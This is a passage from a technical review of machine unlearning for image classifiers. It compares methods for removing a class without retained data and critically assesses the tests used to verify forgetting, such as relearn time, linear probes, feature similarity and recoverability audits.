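| AllCNN, CIFAR-10, 1 class | 90.91 | 84.85 | 57.62 | 86.02 | 91.39 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 1 class | 92.02 | 83.25 | 58.11 | 83.33 | 92.40 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 1 class | 70.31 | 61.81 | 59.65 | 62.14 | 70.36 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 70.31 | 61.80 | 49.86 | 62.58 | 70.13 |

ISPF improved the CIFAR-10 results by 25 to 28 points, and its forget accuracy was zero in every row. The CIFAR-10 figures are also averages over all ten choices of class, so they are more reliable than results for one class picked at random. ISPF matched plain distillation, so forgetting a class no longer added to the loss. The remaining loss of five to nine points comes from copying a network without data, and a better filter would not recover it.

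### Reconstructing the training images

Neither generator above tries to make realistic images. Model inversion does, by searching for images that resemble what the network trained on. In the version by Yoon and colleagues, a generator receives random numbers and a class label, and several losses push its images towards the training data:

- The original network should assign the image its intended label, and should give nearly the same answer after a flip, rotation or crop.
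- The image should be smooth, as natural photographs mostly are, and different random numbers should give different images.
- The averages and variances inside the network should match those of the training set.
- Images meant to resemble the unwanted data should have features close to the average for the examples supplied with the request.

The third condition works because many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep a running mean and variance for each channel. A ResNet-18 has 4,800 such pairs, which form a small statistical record of the training set and remain in the network after the data is deleted. However, the record pools all the classes, so it has no separate statistics for cars and trucks, for example.

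After training the generator, the procedure discards generated images that the network classifies inconsistently. It then separates the images that resemble the unwanted examples from the rest and retrains the network on the resulting set.

To meet the zero-glance constraint, Song and colleagues supplied random noise in place of the real examples. On CIFAR-10, with one class removed and retained samples of 5, 10 and 20%, forget accuracy was 27.51, 12.09 and 6.02%, respectively, and retain accuracy was 77.23, 80.15 and 81.47%. UNSIR did better on both measures at every sample size. At 10%, fine-tuning on the retained sample alone gave 11.30% forget accuracy and 77.16% retain accuracy, so the reconstructed images seem to have raised retain accuracy by three points without improving forgetting.

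That is a harsh test of the method, because the examples guide the generator and determine which images the procedure separates out, and noise can do neither. When the target is a whole class, such as trucks, the network's output for that class could guide the generator without any examples, but Song and colleagues do not report such a version.

Reconstructing the forget class from the model is harmless when the class is trucks. In face recognition, however, a successful inversion would give the provider a new likeness of the person who asked it to delete their pictures, even though the procedure would have read nothing from the forget set, as the formal constraint requires. *CovarNav* (2023) avoids this by reconstructing only the retained classes, but it uses the real forget set for the forgetting.

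### Substitutes made from the forgotten pictures

A provider that still has its truck pictures can use them to learn about the other classes. ZS-PAG, by Chen and colleagues, slightly changes the pixels of each truck picture until the network gives it the label that previously ranked second. A truck that looked a little like a car, for example, is now classified as a car. These adversarial images act as proxies for the retained classes.

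The method does not train on the proxies directly. It uses them to find out which directions in weight space matter to the retained classes. For each layer, it collects the inputs that the proxies produce there and computes a matrix S whose columns span the main directions of those inputs. It then removes these directions from every unlearning step:

w ← w − η(I − SSᵀ)∇ℓ

For example, if a layer has two inputs and all the car proxies have inputs along (1, 0), the projection reduces an unlearning gradient of (3, 2) to (0, 2). A step of size 0.1 then changes the weights by (0, −0.2). The layer's output for a car with input (2, 0) does not change, while its output for a truck with input (1, 1) falls by 0.2. If the first layer's outputs for cars stay the same, so do the second layer's inputs, and the projection can protect each later layer in the same way.

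How well this works depends on whether the proxies and the real cars occupy the same directions. A class that is seldom the model's second-highest prediction for a truck image will have few proxies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the match is best for classes close to the forgotten one. Their theorem is only that the loss on the retained set stays approximately the same, and they give no bound on the change.

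The experiments are more convincing than the theorem. On SVHN, random relabelling without retained data left a retain accuracy of 80.41%. Projecting the updates away from the proxies' directions raised it to 95.01%, while projecting them away from randomly chosen directions lowered it to 59.08%. About 100 proxies per class were enough, and the result hardly changed when the share of successful alterations varied between 52 and 99%.

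ZS-PAG also chooses the false labels for the trucks instead of assigning them at random. It estimates how training on each label would affect the loss on the proxies and picks labels that lower it, with a penalty for staying close to "truck". This raised retain accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points. The full method reached a retain accuracy of 85.47% on CIFAR-10 and 75.54% on CIFAR-100, with forget accuracies of 1.40% and 2.00%. Random relabelling with the entire retained set scored 87.60% and 74.68%, so the proxies did almost as well as tens of thousands of real pictures.

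A few-shot zero-glance provider is in the opposite position, with real images of cars and none of trucks. It could alter the car images until the network classified them as trucks, but they would still contain features of cars, and unlearning on them probably would not affect how the network classifies real images of trucks.

### Rows of the classifier head as class anchors

The zero-shot version of Representation Unlearning needs no synthetic images. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Each class's feature vectors cluster around their average, and that average lines up with the class's row in the classifier head. If the pattern holds, the row for cars, for example, can stand in for the features of all the missing car pictures.

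Almudévar and Ortega leave the network's weights alone and insert a small trainable map g between the feature extractor and the head. Its loss has two parts. The retention part is proportional to

Σ N_c ‖w_c − g(w_c)‖²

summed over the retained classes, where w_c is a class's row and N_c the number of training pictures it had. This keeps g from moving the anchors. The forgetting part takes the features of real truck pictures and pulls them towards the average of all the rows, where they no longer point to any particular class.

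The method therefore needs the forget set and the class sizes. The truck row is as available as the car row and could replace the truck features, so the method might not need the forget set. That would satisfy the zero-glance constraint, but Almudévar and Ortega do not test it.

They acknowledge two weaknesses. If a network shows little collapse, its rows are poor substitutes for the real averages. The feature extractor also does not change, so anyone with access to the weights can bypass g and recover the class. The method therefore protects only a model that outsiders can query without seeing its weights.

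### Reducing sensitivity to the forgotten pictures

In *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use neither retained data nor a substitute for it. They argue that over-unlearning comes from crude forgetting signals, such as random labels, and that a more precise signal would do less damage.

Their signal is input sensitivity, the amount by which a score changes when the pixels change slightly. Training on a picture raises the network's sensitivity to it, and raises it most for the score of the correct class. Networks retrained without the forgotten pictures show a smaller gap between that score's sensitivity and the others'. The method, MU-Mis, reduces the gap by minimising

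‖∇ₓ f_c(x)‖² − ‖∇ₓ f_c′(x)‖²

averaged over the forgotten pictures x, where c is the correct class and c′ is another class that the procedure draws at random each time.

The link between sensitivity and contribution is approximate. The derivation drops several terms and assumes that a picture affects the network's sensitivity to it far more than all the other pictures combined do. The paper supports this assumption with a simple network. The approximation matters less for unlearning a class than for unlearning single pictures, because the most similar pictures are removed together.

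MU-Mis also has a stopping rule that a provider could apply in practice. During unlearning, the sensitivity of the other classes' scores first falls and then recovers, and retain accuracy does the same. The procedure stops once this sensitivity, measured only on the forgotten pictures, returns to a set fraction of its starting value.

MU-Mis removed one CIFAR-100 class from a ResNet-18 in 30 seconds. Forget accuracy was then zero and retain accuracy was 76.42%, compared with 76.41% for the original network and 76.52% for the retrained one. Retain accuracy was 69.76% after gradient ascent without retained data and 65.98% after random relabelling. On a vision transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, MU-Mis reached 82.13%, slightly below SalUn's 83.94%, but SalUn used the retained set and took 81 minutes, while MU-Mis took three.

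MU-Mis and ZS-PAG come within a point or two of the original network, or exceed it, without any retained data. ISPF, which has neither retained data nor the forget set, loses five to nine points. Some of that gap comes from rebuilding the network from random weights, so it doesn't measure only the benefit of having the forget set. Still, a procedure with real images of trucks can identify which parts of the network respond to trucks and leave the other parts alone.

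### Real and synthetic retained data compared

Almudévar and Ortega provide two of the fairest comparisons, which use the same network, the same dataset and nearly the same method. The first is between UNSIR and min-max noise, which is essentially UNSIR with noise in place of the real retained pictures. The second is between two versions of Representation Unlearning, one with real retained pictures and one with rows of the head. The table gives retain accuracy in per cent after removing one class from CIFAR-10, five from CIFAR-100 or ten from Tiny ImageNet.

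| Method | Retained data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | | 93.1 | 73.8 | 59.7 |
| UNSIR | Real | 91.3 | 72.4 | 46.9 |
| Min-max noise | Synthetic | 23.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Representation Unlearning | Real | 93.5 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Representation Unlearning | Rows of the head | 93.2 | 69.3 | 51.6 |

The first pair slightly exaggerates the value of real data, because UNSIR forgot less thoroughly, leaving forget accuracies of 14.1, 18.9 and 46.3%, compared with 0% for min-max noise. But incomplete forgetting can't explain a difference of 70 points. In the second pair, replacing real pictures with anchors lowered accuracy on the retained classes by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on Tiny ImageNet. One vector per class seems to summarize nine well-separated classes adequately, but 190 classes poorly.

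Both pairs compare substitutes with a large retained set. For small samples, the best evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who ran GKT on the same networks as their other methods. GKT and retraining both start from random weights, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how many real images the generated ones can replace. Retain accuracy is again in per cent.

| Dataset and classes removed | GKT, no real data | Retraining, 5% | Retraining, 10% | Retraining, 20% | GFOES, 5% |
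|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 87.41 | 51.50 | 57.92 | 66.37 | 88.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 55.23 | 47.21 | 58.43 | 69.38 | 86.35 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 46.17 | 46.44 | 49.07 | 53.50 | 66.34 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 30.29 | 47.23 | 50.95 | 54.24 | 67.00 |

On CIFAR-10, GKT used the original network and a generator to match retraining on somewhere between 250 and 500 real pictures per class. On Fashion-MNIST, it did better than retraining on 1,200 per class, and it also beat UNSIR, which scored 86.29% with a 5% sample. On CIFAR-100 with ten classes removed, it did worse than retraining on 25 per class. The short retraining schedule probably held the retrained networks back, so GKT would compare less favourably with longer runs.

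GFOES did far better than either on both CIFAR datasets because it keeps the original weights and also has real pictures. Even 25 pictures per class help a lot in preserving what a network has already learned.

ISPF has since narrowed the gap between using no retained data and using a small sample. On CIFAR-10, GKT's retain accuracy ended 35 points below that of its original ResNet-18, while GFOES with a 5% sample ended 3.9 below. ISPF ended 8.7 below in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, ISPF lost 7.7 points and GFOES 4.5. The original networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a 5% sample now adds about three to five points of retain accuracy over no data. None of these experiments tests a distillation method that also uses the real sample, although a provider with a few retained examples could easily train the student on both real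 and generated data.

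## Testing whether the class is gone

Deleting the truck row from the head of a CIFAR-10 classifier reduces forget accuracy to zero and cannot lower retain accuracy. Every car that was classified correctly keeps its label, and a car that was misclassified as a truck now gets the class with the next-highest score, which may be right. These are the two measurements that most papers report, and on them the deletion scores better than any method that Song and colleagues tested, but it leaves the feature extractor unchanged.

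Researchers have therefore looked for tests of what the rest of the network still contains. The row-deleted network is a convenient check on those tests, because any test it would pass gives no information about the extractor.

### Predictions and heat maps

Tarun and colleagues looked at which labels a network gives to pictures of the removed class. They argue that if the network labelled nearly every truck "car", the pattern might reveal what the provider had tried to hide. After UNSIR, the wrong labels were spread across all the remaining classes, and on AllCNN their distribution looked much like the retrained model's.

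The comparison with the retrained model is the useful part, because a network trained without trucks may well classify most trucks as cars, so an even spread of predictions is not in itself a sign of forgetting. The row-deleted network might also pass, because it assigns each truck to the class that used to rank second, which is often the class a retrained model would predict.

GradCAM heat maps, which mark the regions of a picture that contribute most to a class's score, have produced contradictory results. On CIFAR-100, Tarun and colleagues found that the maps no longer highlighted the relevant regions after UNSIR. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues found that the maps still highlighted those regions after UNSIR but shifted elsewhere after GFOES or retraining. In a ResNet, GradCAM usually weights the last layer's feature maps by the class's row in the head, so changing that row alone can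 move the heat map.

Chundawat and colleagues tried to reconstruct images of handwritten zeros, the removed class, by working backwards from the class score. Twelve attempts on the original network produced circle-like patterns, while attempts on the retrained network and the network produced by gated transfer yielded only random patterns. This attack also relies on the network's head, so its failure does not show that the extractor has lost the class.

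### Distance between weights

Song and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after unlearning, separately for the extractor and the head, and assumed that a larger distance means stronger forgetting. UNSIR, gated transfer and GFOES all changed the head substantially, but UNSIR changed the extractor much less than the other two.

If the distance is zero, the extractor is unchanged and has lost nothing, so this test catches the row-deleted network. A large distance is much weaker evidence that the class is gone. Many networks use units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. In a simple network of this kind, doubling one layer's weights and constants and halving the next layer's weights puts the network far from the original without changing any of its outputs. Gated transfer trains a student network from random weights, so the student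 would end up far from the original even if it had copied the truck class perfectly.

Tarun and colleagues instead want the distance to be close to the retrained model's, because a much larger one might reveal tampering. UNSIR moved ResNet-18 about twice as far as retraining did, but it moved AllCNN only about half as far (41.44 against 78.38). Forget accuracy was zero in both cases.

The two groups also disagree about the measurement. In the layer-by-layer plots from Tarun and colleagues, UNSIR changed the CIFAR-10 networks about as much as retraining did, or more, and the changes extended beyond the head. Different learning rates or optimisers might explain this.

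### Feature plots

Song and colleagues' other evidence comes from t-SNE, which plots each picture's feature vector as a point in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. After UNSIR, the forgotten CIFAR-10 class still formed a cluster. Gated transfer and GFOES both scattered it, but gated transfer also distorted the retained classes, while GFOES left them in place. Song and colleagues conclude that UNSIR's forgetting was incomplete and that GFOES removed the class from the features as well.

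The row-deleted network would rightly fail this test, but a retrained model might fail it too. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In the model retrained without those classes, each of them still formed a distinct cluster. Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn scattered the forgotten classes, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because the result differs from the retrained model.

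Song and colleagues cite this work as a reason to examine features, but by its standard the scattering in their GFOES plot could count against GFOES. The scattering could also be correct for CIFAR-10, where a network retrained on nine classes has seen far fewer images that resemble the missing class. A t-SNE plot of a fully retrained model would help to decide between these readings, but their discussion of the plots doesn't mention one. Even with such a plot, points that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate using all 512.

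### Relearn time

A relearning test trains the unlearned model on data that include the removed class and measures how long the model takes to relearn it. Tarun and colleagues count the epochs until the model regains the original model's accuracy on the forget set. Each epoch uses 500 images drawn at random from the whole training set, so when one CIFAR-10 class has been removed, only about 50 of the images show it.

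| Network and classes removed | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | UNSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 1 | 77 | 8 | 54 | 90 |
| ResNet-18, 2 | over 100 | 10 | 7 | over 100 |
| ResNet-18, 4 | over 100 | 13 | 18 | over 100 |
| ResNet-18, 7 | over 100 | 0 | over 100 | over 100 |
| AllCNN, 1 | over 100 | 12 | 18 | over 100 |
| AllCNN, 2 | over 100 | 6 | 7 | 74 |

A short relearn time suggests that the network still retains information about the classes it was meant to forget. Fine-tuning had a relearn time of zero because the network had not forgotten the seven classes. A long relearn time is ambiguous, since a badly damaged network relearns everything slowly. After gradient ascent on seven classes, the ResNet-18 needed over 100 epochs, but its retain accuracy had also fallen from 79.36% to 31.87%.

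The difference between 90 and 77 epochs is also too small to mean much. When Tarun and colleagues varied the penalty on the noise, UNSIR's relearn time on the same network ranged from 90 to over 100 epochs with no clear trend.

Chundawat and colleagues, who also developed UNSIR, later pointed out another problem. Some unlearned models regained much of their accuracy within a few steps and then took very long to recover the rest, so a count that stops only at full accuracy can mislead. They proposed the anamnesis index:

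AIN = rt(M_u, M_orig, α) / rt(M_s, M_orig, α)

Here M_u is the unlearned model, M_s the retrained model and M_orig the original. The function rt counts the training steps a model needs to come within α per cent of the original's accuracy on the forgotten classes, with α set to 5. The ideal index is 1. If the retrained model needs 200 steps and the unlearned one needs 20, the index is 0.1, which suggests that the unlearned model retained much of the information about the class. A value far above 1 may mean that unlearning changed the weights enough for an outsider to detect it.

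With one CIFAR-10 class removed from AllCNN, gated transfer scored 0.81 on the index and min-max noise scored 0.11. On SVHN, gated transfer scored only 0.37, even though its student started from random weights. Either information about the class leaked through the filter or the index depends on other differences between the two networks.

The ratio is unreliable when the retrained model relearns very quickly. On CIFAR-10, gated transfer scored 211 with LeNet and 212 with ResNet9, and Chundawat and colleagues attribute such values to the retrained model reaching the target in a single epoch. Some apparently perfect scores are more misleading. Min-max noise scored exactly 1 with LeNet on MNIST, but that network still recognised almost every picture of the digit it was supposed to forget.

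Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use the whole relearning curve instead of its endpoint. They retrain the model on the forget set and add up the remaining error after each of K steps:

RCD = Σ [error after t steps − error of a model fully trained on the forget set], for t = 0 to K

Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 81%. One model rises from zero to 79% after one epoch and reaches 81% after 90, while another stays at zero until it jumps to 81% at epoch 90. Both have a relearn time of 90 epochs. Summing each epoch's shortfall from 81%, expressed as a fraction, gives about 2.6 for the first model and 73 for the second.

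This fixes the endpoint problem, but a high score can still reflect damage to the model rather than erasure of the class. SalUn scored high in Tran and Woo's experiments, but when they removed 30% of the classes from Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on the retained training pictures was 56.9%, compared with 92.7% for retraining. The score also depends on the step size, although the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across the three sizes Tran and Woo tried.

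### Why the UNSIR results can both hold

The intact cluster in Song and colleagues' plot is compatible with UNSIR's relearn time of 90 epochs because they measure different things. The plot shows whether the extractor still groups the pictures together, while the relearn time is how long the entire network takes to regain its full former accuracy.

A network could keep the cluster, recover most of its accuracy on the class within a few epochs, and then take eighty more to recover the last few points. Tarun and colleagues report only the endpoint, so this remains possible. The last points might also have been hard to recover for reasons unrelated to the class, since UNSIR had lowered that ResNet-18's accuracy on the other nine classes by nearly seven points. Song and colleagues also started from a much more accurate network.

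The plot and the relearn time may not conflict. If a retrained model also groups the missing class together, a network can have an intact cluster and still relearn as slowly as a retrained one. Showing that UNSIR left something behind would require evidence that its features separate the class better than a retrained model's do, and neither the plot nor the relearn time provides it.

### Probes of the extractor

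A linear probe is a new classifier head trained on labelled pictures while the extractor stays fixed. If it recognises the removed class, the features still contain enough information to separate that class from the others.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports results for three methods used to unlearn the CIFAR-10 airplane class from a ResNet-18. Amnesiac, SSD and POUR-P all reached a forget accuracy of zero, but probes still recognised 74.68%, 70.24% and 83.38% of the airplanes, respectively. The paper treats probing as a sanity check, not as a complete comparison with retraining.

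Gao and colleagues also used a test that doesn't train a new head but averages the feature vectors of each class and assigns every picture to the nearest average. After many unlearning methods, this test still classified pictures from the forgotten classes accurately, so the features of each class still lay close together. In the head, the rows for the retained classes still lined up with their averages, but the forgotten class's row no longer lined up with that class's average. Under idealised assumptions about the features, they show that the optimum for gradient ascent is to point that row in the opposite direction and barely move the others, which is almost as superficial as deleting the row.

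But a probe can also succeed on a model that never saw the class. Features such as wheels, windows and metal surfaces, which help to recognise cars and buses, will also separate trucks from frogs. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) reports that newly trained probes could recognise forgotten classes from the features of retrained models. For one retrained model, the training shapes nearest to a piano were all pianos, although pianos were among the forgotten classes. Probe accuracy is therefore evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's.

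### Comparing features on ImageNet

Kim and colleagues built that comparison into their tests. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two models agree on how similar pictures are to each other. Renumbering the features doesn't change the CKA score, so CKA avoids one weakness of weight distance. They also measured how well the features classify new pictures by giving each picture the majority label of its five nearest neighbours.

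The table gives some of their results, in per cent, for removing 100 random ImageNet classes. The last two columns use Office-Home, a separate set of pictures of everyday objects. Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten picture with the remaining class that the original model ranked highest. DUCK moves each forgotten picture's features towards the nearest wrong class.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained model | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
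|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 78.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 29.7 |
| Random relabelling | 6.3 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 44.0 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 38.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 | 80.3 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 90.7 | 79.8 |

Gradient ascent, random relabelling and SalUn were run without retained data and did badly on everything except forgetting. Their features no longer resembled those of either the original or the retrained model. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK had the best overall scores, but all nine methods tested, including these two, produced features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Changing only the last layer gave similar results to changing the whole network, so Kim and colleagues conclude that most of these methods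 mainly adjust the last layer.

The original model's results weaken the test, though. Without any unlearning, its similarity to the retrained model was already 89.8%, and pseudo-labelling raised it by less than two points. Kim and colleagues combine the similarity and nearest-neighbour results from three datasets into one feature score. They don't report that score for the original model, but their formula gives about 0.81. That equals fine-tuning's score and places a model with no unlearning well above SCRUB, a distillation method that did change the features but scored 0.60.

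A network trained on 900 classes learns nearly the same features as one trained on 1,000. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the classes most similar to those in the test dataset, so that retraining would change the relevant features more. As they increased the number of these classes removed from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK still scored high on accuracy, but their feature scores fell. This is better evidence that the two methods leave the extractor close to the original.

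Their results also show the limits of membership inference for whole classes. After gradient ascent, the attack classified 98% of the forgotten pictures as ones the model had never trained on, close to the ideal of 100%, but the model's retain accuracy was 11.4%.

### Recoverability compared with a control

Probes need labelled pictures of the removed class, and the new head may learn something from those pictures that the extractor did not hold. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) measures how much of a class can be recovered from the released model alone. Its audit adjusts only the head and uses no real pictures of any class, except test pictures to score the result.

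The relearning score combines two quantities, with accuracies written as fractions:

R_f = the rise in forget accuracy during the audit, or 0 if it falls

R_r = 1 − the fall in retain accuracy, or 1 if there is no fall

RS = 2 R_r R_f / (R_r + R_f)

If forget accuracy rises from 0 to 0.6 and retain accuracy falls by 0.05, RS is about 0.74. Including the fall in retain accuracy stops a model from scoring well by labeling every input a truck. Dehghani and colleagues subtract the score of a model retrained without the same class. The difference, ΔRS, is the part of the score that could reflect earlier training on the class.

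They tested ten unlearning methods. The table shows the average forget accuracy, in per cent, for eight of them on ResNet-18. The averages cover all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten chosen classes of each other dataset. "Ascent with retained data" combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained data, and DELETE is a recent distillation method.

| Model | CIFAR-10, before audit | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, after | Tiny ImageNet, after | Highest ΔRS, CIFAR-10 |
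|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained (control) | 0.00 | 32.72 | 46.70 | 39.40 | |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 31.98 | 33.50 | 37.80 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.52 | 56.76 | 64.90 | 33.60 | 0.55 |
| Ascent with retained data | 0.01 | 23.07 | 69.30 | 30.60 | 0.11 |
| Random relabelling | 12.84 | 71.57 | 81.90 | 49.60 | 0.58 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 33.18 | 75.00 | 35.80 | 0.12 |
| SalUn | 8.41 | 80.92 | 35.70 | 22.80 | 0.55 |
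| Bad Teacher | 1.13 | 96.24 | 97.10 | 44.20 | 0.77 |
| DELETE | 0.00 | 95.19 | 61.40 | 33.80 | 0.75 |

On CIFAR-10, the audit raised the control's forget accuracy from zero to 32.72%, although the control had never trained on the class. SCRUB's 33.18% would look like a failure to forget without this comparison, but it is practically indistinguishable from the result of retraining on this dataset.

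Bad Teacher and DELETE did worst on CIFAR-10. Their forget accuracies before the audit were 1.13% and zero, but afterwards the networks recognised more than 95% of the removed class. That is nearly three times the control's figure, too large a gap for good general features to explain.

The methods ranked differently on other datasets, so one good result on CIFAR-10 is not a reliable way to judge a method. SCRUB and ascent with retained data looked best on CIFAR-10 but were far above the control on CIFAR-100. SalUn, one of the worst on CIFAR-10, was below the control on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, only random relabelling and Bad Teacher exceeded the control on average.

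The last column gives the largest difference among ten classes, and noise alone will usually make that positive. Fine-tuning, for example, has a highest ΔRS of 0.18, although on average the audit recovered slightly less from it than from the control. The averages are a fairer comparison, but the maximum is useful as a warning about the worst case.

A result below the control doesn't show more thorough erasure either. Ascent with retained data ended at 23.07% on CIFAR-10, but its retain accuracy before the audit was 88.56%, compared with 95.19% for the retrained model. Ascent had probably damaged features useful for any class.

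An audit that recovers nothing is also weak evidence that a class is gone. When Dehghani and colleagues removed five CIFAR-100 classes with DELETE, their audit recovered nothing. But a comparison test that used five real pictures of each class raised forget accuracy to 39.0%, against 8.2% for the control, so the audit had missed information that was still there. They say that failure to relearn a class does not establish complete erasure.

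Neither Kim and colleagues nor Dehghani and colleagues tested UNSIR, GFOES or gated transfer. Except for fine-tuning, the methods they did test use the forget set. For GFOES, the evidence about features is still limited to the plots, heat maps and weight distances that Song and colleagues published.

### What a provider could check

Most of these tests need data that a provider in the few-shot zero-glance setting does not have. Forget accuracy, relearn time and the usual probes need pictures of the removed class. The anamnesis index and ΔRS also need a retrained model, which the provider cannot train from a small sample. Chundawat and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate with training and test data that their methods are not allowed to use. The published scores measure how a method performed in a laboratory, and a provider cannot use them to certify its own model.

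Retain accuracy is the easiest thing to check, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 250 pictures in each of nine classes, a provider might set aside 50 per class for testing, or 450 in total. At an accuracy of 86%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus three points, which is wider than the gap between UNSIR and GFOES. On CIFAR-100, a 5% sample has only 25 pictures per class for both training and testing.

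If the provider has kept a copy of the original model, it can also compare the new model's features with the original's. Kim and colleagues suggest that this comparison could replace one with a retrained model. It would expose a method that had changed only the head, but it would not give the provider a target, because the right amount of change depends on the class. In Kim and colleagues' random removals, the retrained model's features were still about 88% similar to the original's, while the low similarities came from networks that gradient ascent and SalUn had ruined.

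For trucks, the provider could collect new photographs, because the zero-glance constraint covers only the forget set. If the original model recognised most of 300 new trucks and the unlearned model recognised none, the provider could be 95% confident that forget accuracy on similar pictures is below about 1%. The provider could also use these pictures to score Dehghani and colleagues' audit. Without a retrained control, though, a moderate score would be hard to interpret. A recovery of 30% might reflect leftover knowledge or just what good features allow, whereas 95% would be alarming in any case.

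This doesn't work nearly as well for faces. The provider would have to gather new pictures of someone who had just asked it to delete the old ones, or ask that person to send some for testing.

A provider could also rehearse on a class it still has. It could take a copy of the original model, hide the 250 car pictures, and run the procedure to remove "car" using only the other retained classes. It could then measure forget accuracy directly on the hidden pictures, which the original model had trained on. The provider could use the rehearsal to choose learning rates, which it cannot do safely from retain accuracy alone. At the speed Song and colleagues report for GFOES, rehearsing on all nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes would take about an hour and a half. Neither they nor Tarun and colleagues report such a rehearsal. The provider would still have to assume that trucks are no harder to remove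 than the classes it practised on.
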